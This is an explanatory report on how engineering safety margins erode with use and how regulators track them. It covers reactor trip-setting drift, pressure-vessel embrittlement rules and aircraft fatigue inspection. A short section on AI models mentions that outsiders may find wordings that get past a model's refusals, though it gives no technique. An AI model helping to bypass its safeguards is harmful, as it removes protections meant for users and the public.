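# Safety margins that change with use: how they are specified, measured and reported to regulators, and what this means for AI systems

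## What is a safety margin, and how can it change while a system is in use?

A safety margin is the distance between a system's present state and the point at which it would fail or breach a limit. Engineers leave a margin in almost everything whose failure could hurt people, because they never know the loads, materials or future conditions exactly. The margin rarely stays the same. Steel rusts, neutrons make a reactor vessel brittle, and an inspector finds that a gauge has been reading low for years. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, bank risk models and medical devices therefore expect operators to predict such changes, measure again during use, and report what they find. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem, with far less experience of managing it.

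### The terms

Even nuclear engineers use "margin of safety" loosely. Beaulieu (2013), in *Margin of Safety Definition and Examples used in Safety Basis Documents*, pointed out that the US Department of Energy's nuclear safety rule relies on the term without defining it. In mechanical design it means strength divided by load, minus one. For example, a building rated for 423 pounds of explosive and designed to withstand 635 has a margin of 0.5. Beaulieu, who managed safety documents for one of the department's contractors, preferred to define it as the range between two written limits. His example is a reactor that runs at 300 pounds per square inch (psi), with protective devices that hold it below 400 and a safety limit of 450. By his definition, the margin is the 50 psi between 400 and 450. Measured from the normal operating pressure to the safety limit, it would be 150 psi. He also did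 not count the extra 10 per cent of water pressure that designers give a sprinkler system as a margin of safety, although it is partly meant to cover degradation over the years.

The *failure threshold* is the condition at which the system fails, and nobody knows it exactly. In *Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis*, Viktorov (2011), who worked for Canada's nuclear regulator, advised engineers to derive it from experiments and, where data are thin, to place it close to the conditions that a component has survived in tests. The *acceptance limit* is the worst value that a regulator or developer will allow, fixed in advance and set short of the failure threshold. Viktorov explained that the gap is needed because test rigs differ from real reactors in temperature, scale and age, and because there are some effects nobody has thought of. No one can quantify these things, so the size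 of the gap is a matter of engineering judgement. He added that some older limits are at or very near the failure threshold, so a plant could meet them and still be very close to failure.

The *best estimate* is the most likely value of the system's present state, with no deliberate caution in it. The *uncertainty allowance* is the amount that engineers add to the best estimate to cover what they do not know. (Some nuclear documents call this allowance alone "margin".) What is left is the *remaining margin*. For a quantity where higher is worse, such as pressure or temperature:

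M(t) = L − [B(t) + U(t)]

Here M is the remaining margin at time t, L the acceptance limit, B the best estimate and U the uncertainty allowance. The variable t can be calendar time, but engineers often track change against a *measure of use*, such as neutron dose, flight cycles or operating hours. A negative M means that the operator can no longer show that the system meets its limit, though the system may still be some way from failing.

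### Four ways a margin changes

A hypothetical cylindrical steel tank has a radius of 1 metre and a wall 10 millimetres thick, and holds gas at 1 megapascal. The stress in the wall is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, or 100 megapascals. The steel would give way at 250 megapascals, but the regulator allows only 150. The engineers add 20 megapascals to the calculated stress for uncertainty about the wall and the gauge, so the remaining margin is 150 − (100 + 20) = 30 megapascals. Each later row of the table starts again from these values.

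| What happens | Best estimate | Uncertainty allowance | Acceptance limit | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| The system weakens: rust thins the wall to 8 mm | 125 | 20 | 150 | 5 |
| Demand grows: the operator raises the pressure by a tenth | 110 | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Knowledge changes: the true pressure turns out to have been 5 per cent above the reading all along | 105 | 20 | 150 | 25 |
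| The limit changes: the regulator tightens it after a tank elsewhere bursts | 100 | 20 | 140 | 20 |

The corrected gauge reading and the new limit change the margin without changing the tank, unlike rust and the higher pressure. All four kinds of change can also increase the margin. A welder can reinforce the wall, the operator can lower the pressure, a careful survey can halve the uncertainty allowance (which raises the margin from 30 to 40), and good test data can persuade a regulator to relax a limit. Two of the events in the table end at a margin of 20, one because the tank is under more strain and the other because of a stricter limit, and readers can't tell these apart if a report gives only the final figure.

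Nuclear engineers call a case like that of the gauge a "discovery issue". Viktorov's examples include computer codes that had underestimated how strongly a reactor's power would respond to the loss of coolant. When such an error is found, the demonstrated margin shrinks at once, although the plant itself has not changed. The operator can respond by running the plant more gently or changing its design, either of which can make it physically safer. Alternatively, analysts can refine their model and remove some of its conservative assumptions, which restores the calculated margin without making the plant any safer. This can be legitimate, since a crude analysis may have been too pessimistic, but a widening margin is weak evidence of improvement until one knows what widened it.

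Physical ageing can also reduce a calculated margin. Viktorov reported that slow deformation of the pressure tubes in Canadian reactors had reduced margins so much that operators could no longer meet some limits without changing the design, the operating conditions or the method of analysis. He also regarded the prediction that supported a plant's first licence as a target to preserve. He counted using up part of the original margin as a loss of demonstrated safety, to be avoided where practicable, even if the plant stayed within the limit.

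When the tank weakens, M does not change until someone lowers the acceptance limit. If the steel turns brittle and would now break at 200 instead of 250, the stress in the wall is still 100, so M is still 30. One remedy is to write the expected decline into the limit from the start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design, require the hottest point at the centre of the fuel to stay below 5,080°F, and lower that limit by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy drawn from each tonne of uranium (NRC, 2014). After 50,000 megawatt-days per tonne, the limit is therefore 4,790°F, without anyone having to revise the specifications.

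### How US reactor rules layer their limits

*Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes several layers of limits part of every reactor licence, because a single limit would give operators no warning before they crossed it. Engineers derive the figures from the plant's safety analysis. In the simplest case, described in an NRC training chapter, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi and the specifications set the limit at the same figure.

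- A *safety limit* bounds a process variable, such as temperature or pressure, in order to protect the physical barriers that hold radioactive material in. It is the outermost layer.
- An automatic *trip setting* (the regulation calls it a "limiting safety system setting") is the value at which a protective device acts. The operator must choose it so that the device corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit.
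- A *limiting condition for operation* is the least that safety equipment must be able to do while the reactor runs. If the equipment falls short, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.
- A *surveillance requirement* is a duty to test, calibrate or inspect, so as to confirm that the plant still meets the other layers.

Operators usually add an *action level*, a value at which staff must step in before the formal limit is reached. If operating history later shows that a piece of equipment matters to public safety, the regulation requires a new limiting condition for it, even if the equipment played no part in the original accident analysis.

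Under the standard specifications that NRC publishes for Westinghouse plants, equipment fails its limiting condition if it fails a surveillance test or if the operator does not test it on time, apart from a short grace period for late tests. One of these tests checks the predicted reactivity of the core. Reactivity describes how far a chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself, and it changes as fuel burns. The operator must compare measured reactivity with the predicted value after each refuelling and then, typically, after every 31 days' worth of full-power running. If the two differ by more than 1 per cent, the operator has seven days to re-examine the core design and the safety analysis and to set any restrictions needed. If the operator does not do so in time, the reactor must leave power operation within six hours. The requirement applies whether the measured value is above or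 below the prediction, because even a harmless difference shows that the analysts have misunderstood the core.

### Room for drift in a trip setting

The instruments that trigger a trip also drift with use, meaning that their response gradually shifts when the thing they measure has not changed. Drift used to be a very common fault. NRC's *Issue 3* reviewed plant operators' event reports from 1976 to 1978 and found that 10 per cent of them, about 258 a year, concerned trip settings that had drifted past their permitted limits. The agency judged the danger very small, because plants have several kinds of instrument, conditions change quickly in a serious accident, and routine tests catch drift, but it acknowledged that identical instruments in identical conditions may well drift together. The proposed cures were to repair faulty parts or to leave more room between the setting and the limit.

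NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft that the agency did not adopt in that form, explains how much margin a trip setting needs. Technicians can measure the value at which a device trips during a test, but the value at which it would trip in a real emergency differs from that by an error nobody can know in advance. The setting must therefore differ from the limit used in the safety analysis, on the safe side, by at least the instrument's total uncertainty. Engineers size each random part of that uncertainty so that they can be 95 per cent confident that it covers 95 per cent of cases. Since about half of all errors fall on the safe side, the chance that measurement error alone carries the trip past the limit is then at most 2.5 per cent.

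Drift is one of the parts, and engineers have disagreed about how to add it up. Suppose a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25 per cent of an instrument's range per six months, and the plant recalibrates every 24 months. Adding the drift for the four half-years gives 1 per cent, which allows for an instrument that keeps drifting in the same direction. If each half-year's drift is instead treated as an independent random error, the square root of the sum of the squares gives 0.5 per cent. The 2014 draft of the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* called for simple addition. The final guide (2021) describes the disagreement using these same drift figures and endorses an industry standard, but does not itself prescribe either method.

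For example, a hypothetical gauge on Beaulieu's reactor has a range of 500 psi, so drift of 1 per cent is 5 psi. Its other errors, which are independent of drift, come to 12 psi, so the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 12²) = 13 psi. If the reactor's 450 psi is the limit that the trip setting has to protect, the setting can be no higher than 437 psi. That figure already allows for two years of expected drift when the gauge enters service.

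At each calibration, technicians compare the setting they find with the one they left last time. According to the 2014 draft, it is safer to overestimate uncertainty when choosing a trip setting, but safer to underestimate it when deciding how much change between tests counts as normal, because a generous tolerance would hide a failing instrument. A larger shift than expected may mean a broken instrument or a mistaken calculation, so the draft calls for an investigation even when the shift is in the safe direction.

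### When a reactor exceeds its safety limit

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause, record the cause and the corrective action, and keep the reactor shut down until the NRC authorises a restart. Operators of commercial power reactors must also file a written event report.

In 2021, the research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, exceeded a safety limit, and it took about a month to establish this. On 3 February, monitors detected radiation in the exhaust stack during a start-up, and the reactor shut down automatically. Part of a fuel element had melted, though radiation at the site boundary stayed near background levels. On 16 February, according to NRC's *Event at NIST*, the laboratory filed the report that its licence required.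 It was not until 2 March, after staff had studied video and coolant samples, that NIST told the regulator that the metal cladding around the fuel had exceeded its safety limit of 450°C.

NRC's *Technical Evaluation Report* (2023), dated 9 March, set out the grounds for letting the reactor restart, more than two years after the event. The automatic protection had worked as designed. NIST listed seven root causes, including weak operator training, a culture of complacency, and procedures that omitted steps needed to make sure fuel elements were latched in place. None of these is a quantity that a trip setting could be applied to.

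### AI models

A trained AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. In training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs on many examples come close to what the developer wants. The models behind chatbots have billions of weights, and no engineer can tell from reading them what the model will do in every situation, so testers have to run it to find out. The developer also adds *safeguards*, which are measures to keep the model from causing harm. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard that works by changing the weights. Filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users and limits on access are separate from the weights and rely on other software and staff.

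A model's weights are stored numbers that do not wear out, so an untouched copy will be identical in ten years. The NRC's 2014 draft makes the same point about digital trip settings, which are recorded values and do not drift, although the sensors that feed them can. Other things can still change after release. The developer may retrain the model or replace a filter, a customer may connect it to tools that the testers never tried, and an outsider may find a wording that gets past its refusals. That last case resembles the tank's gauge, since the weakness was there on the day of release and only the knowledge of it is new. But correcting a gauge reading does not put more strain on the tank, whereas publishing a way around a safeguard gives other people a method they can use.

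## How do nuclear regulators track a reactor vessel that grows more brittle with use?

The steel of a reactor vessel changes for as long as the reactor runs, unlike a model's stored weights. The vessel is the thick-walled tank that holds the uranium fuel and the hot, pressurised water around it. In *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (2022), Rudland, Hiser and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that engineers did not design the emergency cooling systems to cope with a burst vessel. The NRC therefore requires operators to predict how brittle the steel will become, test samples of it, and change how they run the plant as it ages.

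### Why neutrons make steel brittle

Warm steel is ductile, meaning it stretches and tears slowly before it breaks. Cold steel can be brittle, and a crack in brittle steel may run through the metal in an instant. Engineers mark the change with a figure called the *reference temperature*. The higher it is, the hotter the steel must be before they can count on it to be ductile. Neutrons that escape from the core knock atoms in the vessel wall out of place and help copper atoms gather into tiny clusters. Both kinds of damage make the metal harder to deform, which raises the reference temperature.

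In normal operation the wall is at about 550°F, well above the temperatures at which the steel is brittle. The danger is greater when the wall is cooler and the pressure is still high. Plants pass through such conditions, within limits, whenever operators heat them up or cool them down. A more severe case is *pressurised thermal shock*, in which emergency pumps send cold water into a hot vessel that is still under pressure. The hot steel deeper in the wall keeps the cooled inner surface from shrinking freely, which adds to the tension from the pressure. If the surface has a flaw and the steel there is brittle, a crack may spread through the entire wall.

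So the failure threshold moves with use, because an old vessel may break at a combination of pressure and temperature that a new one would survive. As with the brittle tank, a margin calculated from pressure alone would not reflect this. The NRC's rules on thermal shock therefore track the reference temperature, which rises with use towards a fixed limit. The remaining margin is the number of degrees left before that limit.

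A vessel's use is measured by its neutron dose, or *fluence*, which is the number of high-energy neutrons that have reached each square centimetre of steel. Engineers usually state it in units of 10^19, so a dose of 2 means 2 × 10^19 neutrons per square centimetre. To measure the effect of a dose, technicians break small notched bars of the steel with a swinging hammer at various temperatures and record how much energy each bar absorbs. The *shift* is the difference between the temperature at which irradiated bars absorb 30 foot-pounds (41 joules) and the temperature at which bars of fresh steel absorb the same amount.

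### The formula

NRC's *Radiation Embrittlement of Reactor Vessel Materials* (1988), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.99 Revision 2, contains the method that US operators are expected to use unless they can justify another:

adjusted reference temperature = initial value + shift + margin

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

margin = 2 × √(σᵢ² + σₛ²)

The initial value is the steel's reference temperature before any neutrons reach it. In the formula for the shift, f is the dose in units of 10^19, the logarithm is to base 10, and CF is a *chemistry factor* in degrees Fahrenheit. The two sigmas are the standard deviations of the initial value and the shift.

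"Margin" in this formula means the allowance for uncertainty, so increasing it reduces the remaining safety margin. If errors follow a bell curve, adding two standard deviations should give a figure at least as high as the true value in about 98 per cent of cases.

The chemistry factor depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. For a weld with 0.25 per cent copper and 0.60 per cent nickel, it is 176°F. With 0.05 per cent copper it would be 68°F, which is why the NRC tells designers of new plants to keep copper low. An operator with no information about the steel should assume 0.35 per cent copper and 1 per cent nickel, which gives a factor of 272°F. Losing the records for the weld with 0.25 per cent copper would therefore add 96°F to its predicted shift at a dose of 1.

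The standard deviation of the shift is 28°F for welds and 17°F for the plates and forgings they join, but it need not exceed half the shift. These figures come from the scatter left after statisticians fitted the formula to test results from working reactors. One of the two studies behind the formula used 177 data points.

Dose also falls with depth, because the steel absorbs neutrons. In the guide's formula, the dose x inches into the wall is the dose at the inner surface multiplied by e^(−0.24x), so at two inches it is about 62 per cent of the surface value. Thermal shock calculations use the inner surface, where cooling is most abrupt. The limits for routine heating and cooling depend partly on the steel a quarter of the way through the wall.

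### A worked example

If the initial reference temperature of the weld with a chemistry factor of 176°F is known to be exactly 0°F, the standard deviation of the initial value is zero and the uncertainty allowance is 2 × 28 = 56°F. At a dose of 2, the exponent is 0.28 − 0.10 × 0.301 = 0.250, and 2 to that power is 1.189. The shift is 176 × 1.189 = 209°F, and the adjusted reference temperature is 0 + 209 + 56 = 265°F.

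The thermal shock rule, section 50.61 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a limit of 270°F for axial welds, which run up and down the vessel, and 300°F for circumferential welds, which run around it. Internal pressure stresses a cylinder twice as much around its circumference as along its length, so a crack along an axial weld is more dangerous.

| Dose (10^19 n/cm²) | Shift | Adjusted reference temperature | Remaining margin, axial weld | Remaining margin, circumferential weld |
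|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176°F | 232°F | 38°F | 68°F |
| 2 | 209°F | 265°F | 5°F | 35°F |
| 3 | 227°F | 283°F | −13°F | 17°F |

An axial weld would reach its limit at a dose of about 2.2, while a circumferential weld of the same steel would still be 17°F below its own limit at a dose of 3. The formula also predicts that most of the damage happens early: the first unit of dose adds 176°F, the second 33°F and the third 18°F. Whether real steel levels off like this at higher doses later proved very important.

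### How test data can restore margin

An operator can reduce the allowance by testing steel from its own reactor. Once it has at least two credible sets of results, NRC's guide lets it halve the 28°F standard deviation, which reduces the allowance from 56°F to 28°F. If the results leave the chemistry factor at 176°F, the adjusted reference temperatures at doses of 1, 2 and 3 become 204, 237 and 255°F. The axial weld that was 13°F over its limit at a dose of 3 is now 15°F under it, although the steel is just as brittle as before. The weld would reach the limit at a dose of about 4.4, nearly twice the dose calculated with the full allowance.

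The results usually change the best estimate as well. The operator keeps the shape of the curve but recalculates the chemistry factor by least squares. Suppose the tests found shifts of 190°F at a dose of 1 and 225°F at a dose of 2, where the formula had predicted 176 and 209. The new chemistry factor is about 190°F, and at a dose of 3 the adjusted reference temperature is 245 + 28 = 273°F. The tests have shown the steel to be more brittle than predicted, yet the adjusted temperature has dropped from 283 to 273. This is defensible because two consistent measurements make a much worse result less likely. But anyone who saw only the final figure would think the tests had found the steel less brittle than predicted.

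Under the guide, the operator should use the plant's own data if they give a higher figure than the standard formula. If the data give a lower figure, the operator may use either the data or the formula.

The guide sets five criteria for credible data. The samples should come from the steel most likely to limit the vessel's life, and they should have been irradiated within 25°F of the vessel wall's temperature. The hammer tests must give a clear reading, and a standard steel in the same capsule should behave as it has elsewhere. The measured shifts should normally lie within 28°F of the fitted curve for welds, or 17°F for other steel, though the guide allows up to twice that scatter if the doses span a factor of a hundred or more.

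### What operators must report, and when

Appendix H to Part 50 of the code requires surveillance of any commercial light-water reactor vessel that will receive a peak dose above 10^17 neutrons per square centimetre during its design life, according to the NRC. Before the reactor starts up, the operator places sealed capsules of sample steel inside the vessel. Many sit closer to the core than the wall does, so they collect dose faster and indicate how brittle the wall is likely to become. The operator withdraws the capsules on a schedule approved by the NRC, tests the samples and reports the results.

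For routine operation, Appendix G requires *pressure-temperature limits*, a curve showing how much pressure the vessel may hold at each temperature while the plant heats up or cools down. These limits are part of the plant's technical specifications, the licence conditions that section 50.36 requires. As the steel becomes more brittle, the operator must shift the curve towards higher temperatures, so an ageing plant has a narrower range of permitted pressures and temperatures each time it starts up or shuts down. An overly pessimistic prediction of embrittlement narrows that range for no benefit.

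Section 50.61 applies to pressurised water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the water from boiling. Operators must project the reference temperature to the end of the licence and reassess it whenever the projection changes significantly.

An operator that expects its reactor vessel to exceed the limits in section 50.61 can apply to use section 50.61a instead, which has its own formula and limits (*Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of the code). The operator must apply at least three years before the vessel is projected to exceed the limits. It must also scan the vessel with ultrasound, compare the number and size of flaws with tables in the rule, and record the position and dimensions of every flaw that extends 0.075 inches or more into the wall.

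The operator's duties continue after approval. If new capsule results agree with the rule's formula, the operator has one year from withdrawing the capsule to submit them. If they disagree, it has two years, but must also propose corrected values and apply to amend its licence. A change in the projection is significant if the old figure, the new one or both would exceed the limit before the licence expires, so a change between two values within the limit does not by itself require the operator to file a reassessment.

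If the new projection exceeds the limits in section 50.61a, the operator must take any reasonably practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the vessel wall. If those steps would not be enough, it must analyse what changes to equipment and operation would keep the risk acceptable, and submit the analysis three years before the vessel is projected to exceed the limits. The NRC can then approve operation beyond the limits case by case. As a last resort, the operator may *anneal* the vessel, which means heating it to repair some of the damage.

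Plants have also run formal margin management programmes. In bulletin 16-08, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, argued for dropping them. Plants would still have to meet the requirements in Appendices G and H, which are law.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The 1988 formula was based on data from reactors that were still young. Operators originally held 40-year licences, but many have since renewed them to 60 years, and some to 80. Rudland and colleagues compared the formula with a much larger set of test results from the United States and abroad. They found that it begins to underestimate embrittlement at a dose of about 3, and that the error becomes statistically significant at about 6. By the end of 80 years, 60 per cent of US pressurised water reactors are projected to have passed a dose of 3, and 25 per cent a dose of 6.

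The error is clear for plates and forgings. For welds, such as the one in the worked example, the team had too few results at high doses to draw a conclusion. This gap matters because a weld is the limiting material in about half of US vessels.

The shape of the formula's curve is part of the explanation. The curve flattens at high doses and peaks somewhat above a dose of 20, beyond which it implies that the steel becomes tougher again. NRC staff described this flattening as non-physical. Rudland and colleagues explained that the formula's developers had too little data at such doses to fit the curve properly, and probably did not expect anyone to use it there.

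The scatter was also wider than the guide assumes. About 19 per cent of the results fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with about 5 per cent for a bell curve. The team estimated that the true standard deviation was about 20 per cent higher than the guide's figure. That alone would put only about 10 per cent of results outside the band, so the rest of the excess must come from bias or a few unusually large errors. The 56°F allowance in the worked example therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

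To see how this affected actual plants, the team chose 21 reactors with about 200 separate pieces of steel in total. They deliberately favoured plants likely to have problems, so most were older pressurised water reactors with high projected doses. For each piece, they compared the 1988 formula with one published in 2015 by ASTM International, a standards body, which fitted the high-dose data better. The newer formula raised some reference temperatures at the inner surface by as much as 120°F. But only the most brittle piece in each vessel sets the vessel's limits, and for those pieces the largest increases were about 60°F for plates and forgings and 40°F for welds. Many welds at doses below 4 were less brittle under the newer formula than under the 1988 one.

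### Deferred tests

Capsule tests should reveal when a formula is wrong for a particular vessel. But Appendix H relies on a 1982 edition of an ASTM standard, written when nobody was planning for more than 40 years of operation. Under that standard, the operator withdraws the last capsule when its dose is between one and two times the peak dose the vessel will receive by the end of its life, and may then store the capsule without testing it.

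Operators have often taken "end of life" to mean the end of the current licence, so each renewal postpones the last test. Rudland and colleagues described capsules that had been "triple counted", as the test for 40 years of operation, then for 60, and then for 80. At a plant they called Plant B, the highest-dose results represented about 25 years of operation, although the plant had approval to run for 80.

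The NRC had limited its own power to object in a 1997 administrative letter, which told staff that if a new schedule conforms to the standard, they need only verify that it does, without a technical review of whether the delay is wise. On the team's reading, a plant could comply fully and still reach the end of an 80-year licence with tests covering only the first 15 of its 72 years' worth of full-power running. NRC guidance for 80-year licences asks for at least one capsule test at a dose matching the longer period, but because this is not a regulation, an operator can promise the test and later change its mind.

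In 2019, Turkey Point in Florida became the first US nuclear plant approved to operate for 80 years. WGCU's *Safety Deferred* (2025) reports that the plant had not withdrawn and tested a capsule since 2002, although it had tested one about every five years in its first 30 years. Diane Curran, a lawyer who has worked on nuclear cases since the 1980s, told the broadcaster that safety requirements after renewal had become a matter of negotiation between companies and the NRC.

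Waiting to test a capsule can be reasonable because a plant has a limited number of them, and longer exposure in the reactor provides information about higher doses, where data are scarcest. This cannot justify putting a capsule into storage untested. In the meantime, Plant B's operator has results only from doses at which the 1988 formula works well, which provide no evidence about the doses at which it fails.

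### Low risk in general, less margin at particular plants

Rudland and colleagues first estimated the danger from thermal shock. Their criterion was a frequency of one in a million per year for a crack through the vessel wall. They used a cautious estimate (the 95th percentile) for each of the 21 reactors, projected to 80 years. With the newer formula, the highest frequency for any reactor was 1.6 in a billion per year. With the 1988 formula, it was 370 in a billion, which also met the criterion. For that reactor, the newer formula reduced the estimate by a factor of more than 300, so the 1988 formula can evidently also overestimate the danger by a large amount.

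For routine operation, the team simulated pressurised water reactors cooling at the fastest permitted rate, along the pressure-temperature limit, with a crack already in the wall. The chance of failure passed one in a million once the 1988 formula's prediction was 20°F too low for a crack a quarter of the way through the wall, or 50°F too low for a shallow one. Operators seldom cool a plant that way, and when the team used records of 42 actual cooldowns and leak tests, the chance of failure was generally low.

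Such cracks and cooldowns should rarely coincide, so the team expected the overall frequency to stay well below one in a million per year if the formula was off by less than 100°F, as it was for every reactor in the sample. But at plants with only a few early test results, they thought the error could exceed 150°F by 80 years, and the frequency could then rise above one in a million per year.

They warned about plants with both faults. The formula is least reliable at high doses, and operators have put off the high-dose tests. Two of the three plants the team used as examples had reassuring early results. If no more tests followed and the steel then behaved like the high-dose samples from other reactors, their operators could underestimate embrittlement by up to 180°F, more than three times the 56°F that the guide adds for an untested weld.

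Testing late might not fix this either. The team used invented data to show what could happen when an operator adds accurate high-dose results to its early ones. The old curve is the wrong shape to fit both, so some of the new points would lie more than 56°F from the fitted line. Under the guide's test for scatter, which is meant to screen out bad measurements, those points would count as not credible, even though they reveal a flaw in the formula. The operator would then go back to the generic formula and underestimate the embrittlement by even more. The NRC has sometimes approved other ways of judging credibility.

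The NRC judges changes of this kind by five principles. The team found that three were met: the plants complied with the regulations, the independent barriers against a release of radioactive material would hold for up to 80 years, and risk was generally acceptable. The team was not satisfied that safety margins and monitoring were adequate. It had "high confidence" that operating plants remained safe, but concluded that these two problems together would eventually undermine the NRC's assurance of safety in long-term operation.

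Critics and the NRC's own staff agree more than the press coverage suggests, since both think that some vessels have too few recent tests. The calculations do not support the idea that a vessel is close to bursting. But the team acknowledged that the true frequency of failure could vary by several orders of magnitude from plant to plant, so a fleet average is a poor guide to the condition of one untested vessel.

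### What the Commission decided

The staff sent their proposal to the commissioners who head the NRC on 8 March 2022, in paper SECY-22-0019. They recommended new testing requirements in Appendix H for long-term operation, and a corrected dose curve for high-dose vessels only. Chairman Hanson voted to approve the plan that October (*Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, 2022). NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) lists three later votes: Commissioner Caputo voted partly for and partly against in April 2024, Crowell voted in April 2025, and Marzano voted on 8 July 2025. The Commission adopted the staff's recommendation a week later, more than three years after receiving it.

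In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, Crowell agreed with the staff that current rules let operators delay capsule tests in ways that might not fit the plant's actual operation, and that the problem did not extend to every reactor. In *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, Marzano (2025) specified that the work should cover section 50.61 and Regulatory Guide 1.99 as well as Appendix H, and he wanted operators to have a choice of models.

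According to Poehler's *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (2026), the Commission's instructions reflect both concerns. The new rule should ensure, as far as practicable, that test data cover a plant's whole expected operating period, and it should not tie operators unnecessarily to a single formula. The Commission also asked staff to explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data, as a supplement to testing more samples. In June 2025, shortly before this decision, it had approved the denial of an outside petition about an alternative way to calculate embrittlement (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025).

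Meanwhile, the NRC has begun a much wider revision of its regulations under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The main proposal for reactor licensing appeared on 1 July 2026 and combines 17 measures, Power Magazine reported. The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no changes to section 50.61, section 50.61a, Appendix G or Appendix H.

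Other parts of the proposal could still affect vessels. Renewed licences would last longer, so vessels would receive higher radiation doses. Operators could propose their own risk-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. They could also depart from the NRC's general design criteria without asking for an exemption, including the two that underlie the duties to prevent brittle fracture and run a surveillance programme. How much these changes would matter for embrittlement depends on what the NRC approves in individual cases.

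Work on the embrittlement rule itself is at an early stage. NRC staff released a discussion paper, *Potential Changes to Embrittlement And Surveillance Requirements For High-Fluence Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), on 2 June, and two weeks later Poehler reported that the rule had no schedule yet. A meeting on 17 November 2026 will cover new trend curves, direct measurement of toughness and "material surveillance program flexibilities", according to the notice for NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026). An industry research programme should add 27 high-dose measurements, but not until after 2028. In a 2022 passage that Crowell quoted, the staff warned that deferred tests could weaken confidence in certain vessels in about ten years, more than four of which have passed.

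## How do aviation regulators limit and report wear in aircraft?

Aircraft weaken with use, as reactor vessels do, but many aircraft of the same design are usually in service, and engineers can take an old one apart to see how it has aged. Aviation regulators rely on both facts. They limit how long an aircraft may fly to what the available evidence supports, require airlines to check for cracks on a schedule, and, when a fault is found in one aircraft, can legally require action on all others of its type.

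### Metal fatigue

Metal that easily carries a load once may still crack after carrying it many thousands of times. This is called *fatigue*. Cabin air pressure stretches the skin of an airliner's fuselage during each climb, and the skin relaxes during descent. The most important measure of a fuselage's use is therefore the *flight cycle*, which is one complete flight of any length.

*Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, divides the development of widespread fatigue damage into two phases. In the first, longer phase, tiny cracks form but the structure stays about as strong as when it was new. In the second, the cracks grow and weaken the structure until its strength is below the legal minimum. Measuring the structure's strength during the first phase would therefore give almost no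 warning of the second.

### Safe life and damage tolerance

One way to regulate fatigue is to retire a part after a fixed *safe life*, whether or not it has cracked. Suppose a landing gear part cracks after 60,000 simulated landings in a laboratory. Apparently identical parts can last for very different times, so engineers divide the result by a *scatter factor*. With a factor of three, the airline would replace the part after 20,000 landings. Most of the discarded parts would be sound, but nobody would need to inspect parts for cracks while they were in service. However, a scratch, a corrosion pit or a manufacturing defect can start a crack much earlier than the tests suggest.

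The alternative is *damage tolerance*, in which engineers assume that a crack exists. They calculate how fast it will grow and how much strength the structure will keep, then schedule inspections to find the crack before it becomes critical.

Before requiring damage tolerance, US regulators allowed a third method. From 1956, manufacturers could design a structure to be "fail-safe", meaning that if one piece broke, the others would hold until someone noticed the break during ordinary maintenance. Manufacturers chose this option for most large airliners certified in the 1960s and 1970s. But in an old aircraft the neighbouring pieces may be cracked too, and nobody had worked out how long they would last or told inspectors where to look. In 1978 the FAA dropped the fail-safe option for new designs and required inspections based on damage tolerance wherever practical. Otherwise, manufacturers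 may still design a part to outlast its service without cracking.

### How often to look for a crack

In a hypothetical joint, inspectors can first detect a crack at 20,000 flights, and the crack becomes critical at 32,000. That leaves 12,000 flights in which to find it. With a safety factor of three, the airline must inspect the joint every 4,000 flights. Inspections at 20,000, 24,000 and 28,000 flights could each find the crack.

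If each of three inspections has a 90 per cent chance of finding a crack, independently of the others, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. At 50 per cent, they will all miss it one time in eight. These figures are optimistic, because a technician with poor training or the wrong instrument may miss the same crack every time.

The interval also depends on where the window begins and ends:

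| Case | Crack detectable at | Crack critical at | Window | Inspect every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original joint | 20,000 flights | 32,000 flights | 12,000 flights | 4,000 flights |
| A better instrument finds smaller cracks | 14,000 | 32,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Cracks on either side speed up the failure | 20,000 | 23,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The better instrument justifies a longer interval between inspections, but it doesn't make the joint any stronger. Neighbouring cracks are the dangerous case. If the airline doesn't know about them and keeps inspecting every 4,000 flights, it might inspect the joint at 19,500 and 23,500 flights, while a crack becomes detectable and reaches its critical length between the two inspections.

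### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 was flying at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and structure tore away. The decompression swept a flight attendant overboard and eight other people suffered serious injuries, according to *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. The crew landed the plane on Maui.

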